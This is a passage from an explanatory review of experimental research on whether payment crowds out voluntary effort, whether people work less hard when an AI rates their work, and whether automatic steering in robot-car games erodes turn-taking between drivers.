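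Two other meta-analyses measured performance, meaning how much people do or how well they do it. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli and colleagues, 2014) covered more than 212,000 people in schools, workplaces and physical activities. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better, with or without an incentive, but the link was weaker when the incentive depended directly on performance. Intrinsic motivation predicted quality better than incentives did, while incentives were better at predicting quantity. If the same is true of favours, Maria might read more of Tom's letters for money but explain them less patiently, and a study that only counted letters would not detect the drop in quality.

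Economists have mostly asked whether people do more while they are being paid. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies and converted each into a partial correlation, which measures how closely pay and performance go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with other factors held constant. The average was very small, at 0.046. For prosocial tasks such as giving blood it was 0.035, about half the figure for games.

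Even these numbers are probably too high, because of publication bias. In one of the team's models, a statistically significant positive result was almost three times as likely to be published as an insignificant one. Economists expect pay to work, so they may distrust, rework or abandon a study in which it doesn't. Correcting for this bias lowered the average effect to about 0.02. Only laboratory experiments still had a reliable effect, a weak one of 0.07. None of the earlier meta-analyses in psychology corrected for publication bias, which could favour the opposite result there because psychologists are interested in rewards that backfire.

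A near-zero effect of pay is consistent with Deci's findings. People may have ignored the money, or its appeal may have roughly offset their loss of motivation, as with the payment of 4 in Maria's worked example. Cala and colleagues measured only performance, so they cannot tell which happened. They also suggest that thinking about a reward may distract people from the task.

The meta-analyses therefore suggest that rewards people have to earn tend to reduce what they later do for free, at least with puzzles in a laboratory. They also suggest that pay has little average effect on performance while people are receiving it. Most of this evidence isn't about helping, since the psychological experiments mostly use games and puzzles, and fewer than a third of Cala and colleagues' estimates come from prosocial tasks.

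### What happens after the payment stops

*Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) tested whether payment does lasting damage to cooperation between people, using eight versions of the gift exchange game with 500 students in St. Gallen, Switzerland. The employer offered a wage and named the effort she wanted, from 1 to 20. Each extra unit of effort cost the worker 7 points and earned the employer 35, so a purely selfish worker would choose 1 whatever the wage. In some phases the employer could add a fine or a bonus of up to 80 points, enough to make an effort of 12 worthwhile even for a selfish worker.

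In the simplest comparison, everyone was randomly matched with a partner in each round. Some pairs could use fines or bonuses for ten rounds, then played ten more without them. Effort in those last ten rounds averaged 1.84, compared with 4.24 among people who had used plain wages from the start. Incentives had raised effort to 6.29 while they were available, but almost no one who had a financial reason to reach a certain level of effort went beyond it.

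Previous experience of trust may partly protect cooperation from the effects of incentives. When people played ten rounds with plain wages before the incentives were introduced, their effort afterwards was 2.98, compared with 4.15 for those who never had incentives, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But among pairs who stayed together for the whole session, effort was 12.55 after the incentives, compared with 16.91 without them. These pairs cooperated far more than strangers did, so they had more cooperation to lose.

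The lasting loss came mostly from employers, who no longer trusted workers to reciprocate a generous offer. After a phase with fines or bonuses, they offered lower wages, and workers responded with less effort. This resembles what happens when conditional cooperators come to expect less of each other. Among workers who did more than the minimum, effort still rose with the wage much as before. But among strangers who had started with incentives, more workers chose the minimum at any given wage.

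Evidence from people outside universities is more reassuring. Governments and charities often pay farmers, fishers and herders to protect forests, water or wildlife, and critics worry that these people will stop caring when the payments end. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer et al., 2025) combined experiments in which 2,894 people who use such resources made 44,540 conservation decisions. Payments increased conservation, and after they ended, people on average conserved no less than if they had never been paid. This was true whether the benefits went to the participants' own community or to outsiders.

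The results may differ from the Swiss one because people faced a different kind of decision. In St. Gallen, a worker's effort depended on how far his employer trusted him, so caution on one side led to caution on the other. Someone deciding how much forest to leave standing may have no partner whose offers she needs to match. The average could also hide harm in some places, and the researchers question how well these experiments represent real payment schemes.

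Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, designed an experiment that separates motivation from the price of giving. They asked 2,058 people in 104 villages in northern Senegal to play two donation games. In one game, a participant received 1,200 francs, about half a day's farm wage, and could give any part of it to a local school, clinic or mosque. In the other, she received 1,000 francs and earned a bonus of 200 if she gave at least 200. Someone who gave 500 francs in the first game could give 500 in the second and still keep 700, so the bonus gave her no financial reason to change her donation.

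However, among people who gave between 200 and 1,000 francs without the bonus, the average gift fell by about 13% with it, from 441 francs to 386. Part of this fall may be due to a general tendency to give less in the second game. When the researchers allowed for that, the fall shrank from 56 francs to 36. Larger donors cut their gifts by more, as did wealthier and better-educated people. Some of the larger cuts among large donors would occur by chance, because a person who happens to give a lot in one game will tend to give less in the other.

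The effect of the bonus depended heavily on the order of the games. Giving fell by about 19% when the bonus came second, after people had already given without one. When the bonus came first, people gave no less with it than without it. Lancker and colleagues conclude that a payment does most harm where people are used to giving without payment, and that the harm largely disappears once the payment ends. The second conclusion is less certain. Nobody played two games without a bonus, so lasting harm from an early bonus would look much like a general decline from the first game to the second. The order was also less random than planned. Interviewers were supposed to toss a coin, but 69% of participants began without the bonus, and some interviewers may have skipped the toss. The results were similar among interviewers whose records looked random.

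These studies cover very different lengths of time. The games in Senegal were minutes apart, the Swiss sessions lasted two hours, and Gneezy and Rustichini watched the day-care centres for four weeks after the fine. Longer follow-ups have mostly found no harm, as with the blood donors in the previous section. The Swedes who were offered money got later vaccinations at the usual rate. IZA World of Labor describes a scheme in rural India that monitored teachers and paid them for attendance, and absenteeism stayed lower after the scheme ended. Lancker and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vorlaufer and others that found no effect six years after a conservation payment stopped. They also list studies that did find lasting harm, so the question remains open, but on present evidence such harm is the exception.

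### Do markets make people less generous?

Being paid for one task is brief compared with a lifetime of buying and selling. If people learn their values from the situations they meet most often, societies with more trade might become less generous. Researchers have studied this question with laboratory markets and by comparing societies.

In *Morals and Markets*, Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) let participants in Germany choose between receiving 10 euros and saving a healthy young mouse. If they took the money, the mouse was killed. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have been killed if not for the experiment. When people decided alone, 46% took the money. Other participants were paired as buyers and sellers, with each seller in charge of a mouse. They bargained over how to split 20 euros, and if they agreed, the mouse was killed. In this market, 72% of sellers were willing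 to let the mouse die for 10 euros or less. In a market with several buyers and sellers, the share was 76%.

Falk and Szech suggest that traders share the guilt, see others doing the same and concentrate on the price. But the traders also had several rounds in which to give in, while people in the other group decided only once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir had some people make the decision repeatedly without a market. Moral behaviour declined there too, and they concluded that repetition could explain what had looked like an effect of trading. An hour in a laboratory market can also show only how people behave while they trade, not whether they are less generous afterwards.

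Comparisons of societies come closer to showing the effect of long exposure to markets, and they suggest the opposite. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, the fifteen-society study discussed in the previous section, Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010) also measured how much each society relied on markets. They used the share of a household's calories that it bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering. People in societies that bought more of their food made fairer offers to anonymous strangers.

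One interpretation is that people learn to deal fairly with strangers through regular trade. The causation could also run in reverse, since markets may grow more easily where people already treat strangers fairly. The games, in which people divide money with someone they will never meet, also resemble a market more than family life, so a hunter who gives a stranger little may still share all his meat with his neighbours. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that markets make people selfish in general, but it does little to show whether neighbours who trade do each other fewer favours.

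The two findings from the fifteen societies are compatible. A fine can reduce generosity in a particular game because it changes what the situation seems to be about. Long experience of markets can still go with greater fairness, perhaps because years of trade change what people expect from strangers.

### When crowding out appears

Payment can only crowd out motivation that people already have. In Senegal, the people who gave most without a bonus cut their gifts most when offered one. *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior* reports consistent results from three experiments with 2,203 adults and a donation campaign among 22,468 university alumni. Making a reward more prominent worked better on people who had little wish to give than on people who already wanted to. The same payment could therefore attract new donors and put off a cause's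 most loyal supporters, and total giving would depend on how many there were of each.

It also matters whether people helped for free before payment was introduced. The Haifa parents, the charity collectors and the Senegalese villagers who started without a bonus could all compare the payment with an earlier unpaid arrangement, but American blood donors were used to gifts. When payment has always been part of an activity, people have no reason to wonder why someone introduced it.

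Among rewards that people have to earn, small ones are the riskiest. The drop among charity collectors was far larger at 1% than at 10%, and $2 did little for the people accepting electric shocks. A large enough reward can make up for the motivation it displaces, but people may still be less interested in the cause and less willing to continue without pay. Size does not explain everything, since the Swiss villagers turned down thousands of dollars, at least in an interview.

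The form of the reward can matter more than its value. Public recognition increased collections while a 1% commission reduced them, women in Gothenburg remained as willing to help when they could give their payment away, and surprise rewards did no harm in the laboratory. In each case, people could accept the reward without seeming to have acted to get it. Similarly, performance pay was associated with lower motivation only where employees felt controlled by it. Who or what evaluates the work may also matter in this way, and in the experiments with AI, the AI is the evaluator.

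Lasting harm seems most likely where people depend on each other's trust. Removing the fines and bonuses in St. Gallen was not enough to restore cooperation, because someone had to make the first generous offer. A blood donor does not need to trust other donors, which may be one reason donations recover easily.

Experiments have directly varied only some of these conditions, chiefly the size of the reward, its form and the order in which people encountered it. The evidence for the rest comes from comparing studies that also differ in country, task and period. These conditions give good reason to expect trouble if Tom offers Maria a dollar a letter after years of free help, and much less trouble if he gives her an unexpected bunch of flowers.

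## Do people work less hard for a cause when an AI judges them?

Some people do, mainly those who care little about the cause. In the most direct test so far, weakly committed volunteers spent 11 to 14% less time on a charity's fundraising messages when they expected an AI, rather than people, to rate them. Strongly committed volunteers showed no detectable drop. The weakly committed may have worked less because they lost some of their motivation, or because they saw little point in working hard for a judge they thought could not recognise good work.

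### Control by people and by algorithms

Economists studied supervision by people long before they studied supervision by AI. In the best-known experiment, described earlier and reported in *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld 2004; journal version 2006), an employer could impose a minimum output on a worker. An employer who expects a worker to be selfish should always impose one. Most employers did not, and their workers produced more than the workers of employers who did. This loss of voluntary work is the "hidden cost" of control. Control also makes the least willing workers produce something, but in the original experiment the loss was larger than this gain.

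Later studies have also found hidden costs of control, but these usually don't outweigh the benefits. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) repeated the experiment four times with 476 people. Control again reduced voluntary work, but usually by too little to cancel its benefits. Yet participants' answers to a questionnaire about imaginary jobs were as negative about control as those in the original study. When another 228 people played the game for a flat fee, so that their choices didn't affect anyone's earnings, the hidden costs did outweigh the benefits. People may find it easy to promise a trusting employer extra work when the promise doesn't reduce their own earnings. Surveys about AI bosses could exaggerate the hidden costs for the same reason. Results also differ between countries, and Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) suggest that a country's institutions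 may influence how people react to control.

If an algorithm decides whether to impose a minimum output, the worker learns little about what the employer thinks of her, so she has less reason to feel distrusted when the minimum is imposed and less reason to feel trusted when it isn't. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, tested this online with 244 pairs of people, mostly students in Vienna. The worker had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 sliders to their midpoints, and each correct slider earned 12 points for her and 12 for the employer. When the minimum was imposed, she earned nothing unless she reached 4, 13 or 26 correct sliders, depending on her group. In half the pairs, the employer decided in each of five rounds whether to impose the minimum. In the other half, an algorithm decided on the employer's behalf. The workers did not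 know that it chose at random, with equal odds.

Workers performed better when human employers imposed the minimum than when they did not, but performance did not change when the algorithm imposed it. The level of the minimum made no difference in either case. Workers with a minimum did equally well whoever had imposed it, so the contrast does not show that people work harder for a human supervisor. It came from the workers without a minimum, who did somewhat less when a human had chosen not to impose one than when the algorithm had. Reciprocity predicts the opposite, since workers should repay an employer who trusts them.

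The evidence is also weak. The difference between human and algorithmic control narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.058), and the planned analysis of the first round found no effects. Human employers chose when to impose the minimum, while the algorithm imposed it at random, so the effect of human control is harder to isolate.

Workers with human employers performed better under control but reported being less motivated. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their motivation at 3.4 under control and 4.0 without it. Workers with the algorithm rated theirs at 3.8 in both cases.

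### Writing for a food bank

Whereas the slider task benefited an employer, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) studied work for a charity in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*. They recruited 2,280 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and asked whether they would give a few minutes to a prosocial task. The 1,491 who agreed then learned that they would write a message encouraging donations to a local food bank.

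The researchers randomly told volunteers that either "a group of people" or an AI algorithm would rate their message. They also offered some volunteers performance pay of one cent per rating point, up to a dollar, plus $10 for a message among the 20 best. They secretly timed the writing, and afterwards had 1,000 other people rate the messages to compare quality between groups.

Unpaid volunteers with human judges wrote for 294 seconds on average. Performance pay added about 42 seconds, or 14%, so money did not crowd out effort while it was on offer. With pay, volunteers wrote for about 23 seconds less if the judge was an AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. Without pay, the difference was only 7 seconds and could easily be chance.

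These averages conceal a split that the researchers had planned to look for. Before the task, they had asked how strongly the government should prioritise food shortages over other social problems, on a scale from 0 to 100, and they divided the volunteers at the median answer of 80. It is an indirect measure of commitment, but people above the median also donated 27% more of their bonus to the food bank. The published estimates, adjusted for demographic differences, imply these changes in writing time:

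| Comparison | Weakly committed | Strongly committed |
|---|---|---|
| AI instead of human judge, no pay | −36 seconds | +22 seconds |
| AI instead of human judge, with pay | −40 seconds | −10 seconds |
| Pay instead of no pay, human judge | +30 seconds | +55 seconds |
| Pay instead of no pay, AI judge | +26 seconds | +23 seconds |

The AI judge clearly reduced effort among people weakly committed to the cause, with or without performance pay. Among the strongly committed, its effect was not distinguishable from zero in either case. Performance pay raised effort in both groups, but among the weakly committed it did not narrow the gap in effort between those judged by an AI and those judged by a human.

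Message quality fell less than the drop in writing time would suggest. Weakly committed, unpaid volunteers' messages scored 3.5 points lower out of 100 with an AI judge. Quality was only loosely related to writing time, as an extra 162 seconds was associated with an improvement of 0.08 standard deviations. A charity might hardly notice the difference in any one message.

Volunteers might have disliked the AI because they expected it to count statistics and ignore feeling. To test this, Abel and colleagues told half of the unpaid volunteers with an AI judge that it would be "human-like" and would assess how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable each message was. This description was accurate, because their instructions to the model, GPT-4, included those criteria. Volunteers who were told this were 22 percentage points more likely than those with the ordinary AI judge to expect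 emotional language and anecdotes to score well. But they did not rate the AI as fairer or better at finding effective messages, and they wrote for about 16 seconds less, though that difference may be due to chance.

### More words, less care

Time is an imperfect measure of effort because people can write more in less time. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. They told 105 of them that ChatGPT would judge the captions and 103 that a graduate would. In both groups, the criteria were that a caption should be interesting, effortful and accurate. Each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image earned a dollar. Because participants competed only with others who had the same kind of judge, believing that the AI was lenient gave them no reason to try less hard.

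People with the AI judge wrote longer captions than people with a human judge (251 characters on average, compared with 229) but spent less time on each (85 seconds, compared with 94). They also pasted text into 20% of their captions, compared with 10%. Much of the pasted text probably came from AI tools. Pasting accounts for the difference in time, but not for the difference in length. Twenty-six people who pasted in almost every round did most of the pasting, so the difference in pasting rates depends on a few people.

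Whether people wrote better captions for a human or for the AI depends on how the captions are compared. Almog and colleagues had both ChatGPT and three graduate students grade all the captions out of 9, regardless of which judge the writer had expected. ChatGPT gave higher grades to captions written for a human, 6.32 compared with 6.05. The students slightly preferred those written for the AI, 5.07 to 4.97, but they also liked long captions. When the researchers compared captions of equal length, both ChatGPT and the students preferred the ones written for a human, by 12 to 21% of a standard deviation.

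This adjustment helps show how much care people took, but it can mislead an employer. People wrote longer captions partly because an AI was judging them, and longer captions often contain more detail. A business that only wanted captions its human readers liked would have lost nothing by announcing an AI judge, though it might still worry that people put less care into each line.

Participants also rated how happy a high score from their judge made them, apart from the money. The average rating was 4.41 out of 5 with a human judge and 4.09 with ChatGPT. People may take more care when they value the judge's approval.

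### Trust, generosity and help for colleagues

An AI judge might also affect what people do outside the task it evaluates. After the slider task, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling had the same two people play a trust game, with the worker as the investor. Workers who had been controlled were less likely to send anything at all, although control did not affect the average amount sent. The researchers found no difference between workers controlled by the employer and those controlled by the algorithm. An employer may therefore be unable to protect a working relationship by letting software set the demands, even if workers resent the software less. The workers may have assumed that the employer had some say in what the algorithm did.

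Abel and colleagues also gave volunteers the optional task of writing hashtags for the campaign. Among weakly committed volunteers who weren't paid for performance, those with an AI judge spent 16% less time on it. Donations from the bonus were 4.5 to 6% lower in the groups with an AI judge, but the difference could be due to chance.

About a week later, the volunteers learned whether their message had scored above or below the median, and the researchers invited them to write a campaign slogan for no extra money. On average, those with an AI judge worked on it as long as the others. Among unpaid volunteers who received bad news, those judged by AI worked about 13 seconds (20%) less than those judged by people, but this difference is of borderline significance. Good news improved people's opinions of both kinds of judge, but the gap between the two remained. The slogan task came just after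 the AI's verdict, so it does not show what happens once people no longer have an AI judge.

*Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation* (Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 3,153 people, some of which used field data. The researchers found that people were less inclined to help colleagues when algorithms carried out management tasks. They attribute this to people under such management coming to see colleagues more as tools than as people with feelings. If they are right, the AI affects relationships in which it plays no direct part, and doubts about its accuracy would not explain that effect.

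One study, described by TUM School of Management (2024), asked people to imagine a job in which a manager either worked alone or used an algorithm. The algorithm made people less willing to help when it evaluated performance, but not when it planned schedules, so the type of task mattered, not just the presence of software. However, repetitions of Falk and Kosfeld's experiment show that people can react more strongly to imagined supervision than to real supervision.

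Workers can also stay motivated when an AI manager cuts their pay. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports on 382 people who did repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or both. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but workers did not feel less motivated or less fairly treated. The researchers attribute this to workers reacting less emotionally to evaluation by an AI. Workers normally respond to low wages with less effort, which gives employers a reason to be generous. Those who do not take an AI's decisions personally may stop protecting themselves in this way. The same indifference would explain why ChatGPT's praise pleased people less.

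### Lost motivation or a poor judge?

If Maria writes a message for the food bank and thinks the judge cannot tell good writing from bad, it is sensible of her to spend less time on it. The model from the earlier discussion of payment can be extended to show how this differs from lost motivation. Let *q* be the share of the reward for extra work that Maria expects to receive, given how well the judge recognises quality. Her effort is then

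*a* = (*q* × *s* + *m*) / *c*,

where *s* is the reward, *m* her own motivation and *c* the cost of effort.

Suppose *c* is 1, *m* is 6 and *s* is 5. With a perfect judge, *q* is 1 and Maria does 11 units of work. With a poor judge, *q* might be 0.6 and she does 9. She also does 9 if the judge is perfect but working for a machine lowers *m* to 4. An observer cannot tell the two explanations apart while she is paid. Without pay, she does 6 units if the only problem is a poor judge, but 4 if she has lost motivation.

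In the food bank experiment, people weakly committed to the cause spent 36 fewer seconds writing without pay and 40 fewer with pay when an AI judged them. Lost motivation predicts this pattern better than worry about losing money to a poor judge, because the drop was nearly as large without pay. Unpaid volunteers may still have minded a poor judge because they wanted a good rating or wanted the food bank to use the best messages. The second reason seems less likely, because strongly committed volunteers should care most about which messages the food bank uses, and they did not cut back.

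The volunteers did doubt the AI's competence. When there was no pay, they rated its ability to identify effective messages 1.1 points lower than that of human judges on a scale from 0 to 10, and its fairness 0.7 points lower. Among the weakly committed, controlling for perceived competence reduced the unpaid gap in writing time from 41 seconds to 31, about a quarter. (This analysis covered only the weakly committed and put the gap slightly higher than the 36 seconds above.) Controlling for perceived fairness reduced it by only 3 seconds. Doubt about competence therefore explained more of the gap than perceived unfairness did, but most of the gap remained. A single rating is a crude measure of doubt, so doubt could explain more of the gap than this. It could also explain less, if people who had made little effort justified this by giving the judge a low rating.

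The AI judge had its effect on the people who cared least about the food bank, which does not easily fit the usual sense of crowding out as lost motivation either. Payment tends to do the most damage among people who care most, as with the larger donors in Senegal. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite similar evidence that monitoring reduced performance most among intrinsically motivated workers.

A simpler explanation may be that weakly committed volunteers were writing partly to impress whoever read the message, while strongly committed ones were writing for the food bank. An AI judge would take away only the first motive. This would explain why pay made no difference to the gap, and it fits with the captioners enjoying praise more when it came from a person. If so, the volunteers lost an audience, as voters did in the Swiss postal voting reform, and their wish to help for its own sake may be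 unchanged. No one has tested this explanation directly, and the human judges were strangers whom the volunteers would never meet.

Whether better AI evaluators would close the gap depends on why people put in less effort. If it is because they think the AI is inaccurate, the gap should close once they learn that it recognises good work. Improving the model would not be enough, because the volunteers knew only that "an AI algorithm" would judge them, not how accurate it was. If people put in less effort because no person will read their work, the gap should remain even with a perfect AI judge.

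Some evidence counts against the more hopeful prediction. Volunteers who used AI several times a week thought better of its ability to judge messages, but an AI judge reduced their effort no less than it did other volunteers'. Those with a favourable view of technology also rated the AI's ability more highly, yet when unpaid they spent about 32 seconds less writing for an AI judge than for human judges. Volunteers with a less favourable view showed no such drop. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so other differences between these groups could explain the results.

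A better test would show some volunteers proof that the AI predicts donations as well as human judges do, and separately promise some that a person at the food bank will read every message, even though the AI scores them. If the proof restores their effort, they had doubted the AI's judgment. If only the promise does, a charity could keep the AI and still get the extra work, provided somebody reads the messages.

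## Do people stop taking turns when a machine settles the conflict for them?

In the main experiment on this question, pairs of players drove small robot cars towards each other on a single road. Players whose cars steered out of the way automatically never took turns giving way, although they crashed less and earned more than players who steered for themselves. They may have become less willing to give way, or they may have had no reason to.

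At the food bank, people still did the work and an AI judged it. In the driving experiment, a machine settled part of what two people would otherwise have had to work out between themselves, as a scheduling program does for tenants who share a washing machine.

### Two cars on one road

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) recruited 300 people in the United States and paired them at random. Each player drove a toy-sized robot car over the internet and saw the road through its onboard camera. The two cars started at opposite ends of the road, and each player earned a bonus for reaching the other end. The bonus began at $1.50 and fell to nothing over 30 seconds. To avoid a head-on crash, at least one player had to drive off the road, which slowed the car by 75%. Each pair played ten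 rounds, and players who crashed earned nothing for that round.

The researchers divided 120 of the 150 pairs among four kinds of car. Manual cars only gave a warning when the other car came close. Cars with automatic braking also stopped once, and the player then had to decide what to do. Cars with automatic steering swerved off the road at the last moment. The fourth kind had both systems. Half of the pairs with each kind of car could send each other two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", so there were 15 pairs for each combination of car and messaging. The other 30 pairs took part in a separate test, in which the steering assistance changed halfway through.

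The steering system followed a simple distance rule, so it was far less sophisticated than a chatbot or an AI agent. It is relevant here because of the decision it took over.

### How automatic steering changes the payoffs

Game theorists call this the game of chicken. Suppose an unobstructed drive is worth *b* = 10 and steering off the road by hand reduces a driver's payoff by *c* = 4. If the car swerves automatically, the reduction is *c*\* instead. The table shows each player's payoff. Its last column applies to the cars with both systems, discussed below.

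| What the players do | Manual | Automatic steering, *c*\* = 3 | Both systems, *c*\* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You go straight, the other swerves | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| You swerve, whatever the other does | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both go straight | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Two rounds of taking turns | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Two rounds of both swerving | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Two rounds of both going straight | 0 | 14 | 10 |

A manual driver's best choice depends on the other player. If he goes straight, she should swerve and earn 6 instead of 0. If he swerves, she should go straight and earn 10 instead of 6. Over two rounds they do best by taking turns, which earns them 16 each, compared with 12 if both always swerve. But whoever swerves first has no guarantee that the other will swerve in the next round.

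With automatic steering at a cost of 3, going straight is always best. It earns 7 instead of 6 if the other player goes straight, and 10 instead of 6 if he swerves. If both players go straight every time, each earns 14 over two rounds.

Shirado and colleagues call the new game a prisoner's dilemma, but in a standard prisoner's dilemma, both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In this game, players earn 6 each if both swerve and 7 each if both go straight, so two selfish players do better than two polite ones. They could do better only by taking turns, which would earn them 16.

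Even that loss depends on the cost of automatic steering. Over two rounds, players earn 2*b* − *c* by taking turns and 2*b* − 2*c*\* by going straight, so taking turns is better only if *c*\* is more than half of *c*. If automatic steering cost 1, players would earn 18 over two rounds by going straight and less by taking turns.

### No turns, but higher earnings

The researchers counted a round as turn-taking if it was part of a sequence in which first one player gave way and then the other.

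| | Manual | Automatic braking | Automatic steering | Both systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking without messages | 5.3% | 7.3% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Turn-taking with messages | 24.7% | 32.0% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Players sent a message, where they could | 42.3% | 27.7% | 15.3% | 17.7% |

Messages increased turn-taking among manual drivers from 5.3% of rounds to 24.7%. Turn-taking was highest, at 32.0%, among players with messages and automatic braking, but the apparent benefit of braking could be due to chance. With automatic steering, no pair took turns. Each percentage is based on 150 rounds played by 15 pairs.

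With automatic steering, players rarely even gave way, which is the first step in taking turns. Without messages, one player gave way to the other in 34.6% of manual rounds but in only 4.7% of rounds with automatic steering. Players with automatic steering drove faster, stayed on the road and usually let the car swerve. When they did send a message, the other car had often passed before its driver could see the message.

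Shirado and colleagues also rated how selfishly people drove by comparing each player's own progress with how much she helped or delayed the other player. Purely self-interested driving rose from 13.6% of the time in manual cars to 79.3% with automatic steering. However, the researchers gave players no credit for helping when the car swerved by itself, because the players had not intended to help, so those who left the swerve to the car counted as self-interested almost by definition. Without messages, players drove in a purely self-interested way 88.0% of the time and left the swerve to the car 88.3% of the time. With messages, the figures were 70.7% and 71.0%. The rating therefore mostly reflects how often people relied on the assistance, and it is weak evidence that they became more selfish.

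Among pairs who could send messages, average earnings per round rose from $0.558 with manual cars to $0.654 with automatic steering. Players with automatic steering earned more than even the successful turn-takers in the other groups. Automatic steering may have cost them less than half as much as giving way by hand, or they may have gained by driving faster once they no longer feared a crash. Pairs with automatic steering might have earned still more by taking turns, but none tried it.

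The researchers suggest that players lost the opportunity for reciprocity. Manual drivers earned 14.7% less than players with automatic steering, which the researchers call a "surcharge" for this opportunity. But the players did not choose their cars, so the figure does not show that anyone would willingly have accepted lower earnings in exchange for it.

The survey after the game gives the idea some support. People were more satisfied with partners who had given way to them, regardless of how much they had earned. Yet in slides from a talk, *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*, Shirado (2025) reports no difference in satisfaction between the kinds of car. He uses "AI-powered individualism" to mean successful coordination between AI-assisted people who have no willingness to coordinate. The experiment shows that they did not coordinate, but it doesn't show that they were unwilling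 to.

*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main result in an experiment with 240 people that compared robot cars with virtual ones. With virtual cars and no steering assistance, players took turns in 15.3% of rounds without messages and 17.3% with them, but they never took turns with automatic steering. The virtual cars are the better check on the earlier result because some of the robot car sessions may be the same ones reported in the 2023 paper. The robot car results in the two papers are nearly identical, and the researchers cite a preregistration from 2022.

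Players' comments suggest that the assistance changed what they paid attention to. One person with automatic steering "wasn't really concerned about the other driver" and concentrated on the bonus. A driver without it, who ended up taking turns with the other player, explained, "I am courteous in real life." These comments are consistent with a loss of concern for the other player, but also with substitution, because a player whose car avoids crashes by itself has less need to think about the other driver.

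### After the assistance ended

To test whether the effect would last, Shirado and colleagues gave 15 of the remaining pairs automatic steering for five rounds and then switched it off. All the players could send messages, and the researchers told both players in each pair about the change. The players now had to avoid crashes themselves, so they again had a reason to take turns.

Pairs who lost automatic steering after the first half of the game did not start giving way significantly more often in the second half, relative to the change among pairs who kept it throughout (*P* = 0.826). The researchers concluded that the harm to reciprocity persisted after the assistance ended.

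This is weak evidence of persistence. A high *P* value means only that the researchers did not detect a recovery. The result comes from 15 pairs and five rounds, and a single exchange of turns takes at least two rounds. The researchers would probably have detected a full and immediate recovery, because they detected the opposite change with the same number of pairs. Another 15 pairs gave way much less often after switching from manual to automatic steering halfway through (*P* < 0.001). But the researchers could easily have missed a partial or slower recovery.

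The researchers compared these players with others who still had automatic steering, which tested whether switching it off changed anything. To measure lasting harm, they would need a comparison with people who had driven manually from the start.

If the effect did persist, the players may have got used to driving fast, become less willing to give way, or expected the other player to keep going straight after watching him do so for five rounds. Researchers could test the last explanation by asking players what they expected, or by giving them a new partner who had always driven manually. If they gave way normally to the new partner, their willingness to give way would still be intact.

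Yasseri and colleagues accept that the effects persisted, but point out that a stable social norm also requires people to reinforce it over many encounters. Five more rounds with the same partner, in a task that took about 18 minutes, cannot show that a norm has changed.

### Supporting or replacing people's decisions

Shirado and colleagues attribute the difference between braking and steering to human agency, meaning people's control over their own decisions. Automatic braking supports that control because the car stops and gives each player time to work out what the other will do, but one of them still has to give way. Without messages, automatic braking raised the share of rounds in which one player gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%. Automatic steering replaces that control because the car settles the conflict if the players do nothing.

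The researchers suggest that replacing people's decisions could reduce reciprocity in two ways. It may change the payoffs so that giving way no longer makes sense. It may also remove the shared problem that gave the players a reason to deal with each other.

They used the cars with both systems to test whether payoffs were the whole explanation. These cars stopped once, and if the player drove on, they slowed down by 75% before swerving. This made automatic steering cost more than giving way by hand, as in the last column of the payoff table, where it costs 5 instead of 4. Once again, taking turns gave the highest payoff. Players often gave way, but even with messages they took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, compared with 24.7% for manual drivers.

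This suggests that payoffs are not the whole explanation, but the evidence is less clear than it looks. Without messages, manual drivers also took turns in only 5.3% of rounds. The entire difference comes from pairs who could send messages, and players with both systems sent far fewer of them. They may have had less need to. In the payoff table, a manual driver who meets someone determined to go straight gains 6 by swerving, while a driver with both systems gains only 1. Taking turns is still best for two drivers with both systems, but they lose much less than manual drivers do if they fail to agree on it.

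Speed also complicates the explanation. Automatic braking slowed the cars down, which made it easier to see what the other player was doing. Automatic steering encouraged people to drive fast, so even players who gave way often did it too late for the other to benefit. A clearer test would keep speed and payoffs the same and vary only who decides. For example, one car could suggest whose turn it was to give way, and another could enforce the same turns automatically. If players with the first car took turns better than players with the second once both systems were off, that would be stronger evidence that making the decision themselves had mattered.

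Shirado's proposed remedy is "relational AI", which takes account of the relationship between people instead of serving each person separately. In *Relational AI* (Claggett, Kraut and Shirado, 2025), people chatted with a partner from their own group or another group, then played a prisoner's dilemma. Some received suggested messages based only on their own survey answers, while others received suggestions based on both partners' answers. Shirado's slides describe the second kind as changing how people said things, not what they said. Both kinds count as support, since people still chose what to send and whether to cooperate.

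### Agents that always cooperate, take orders or copy

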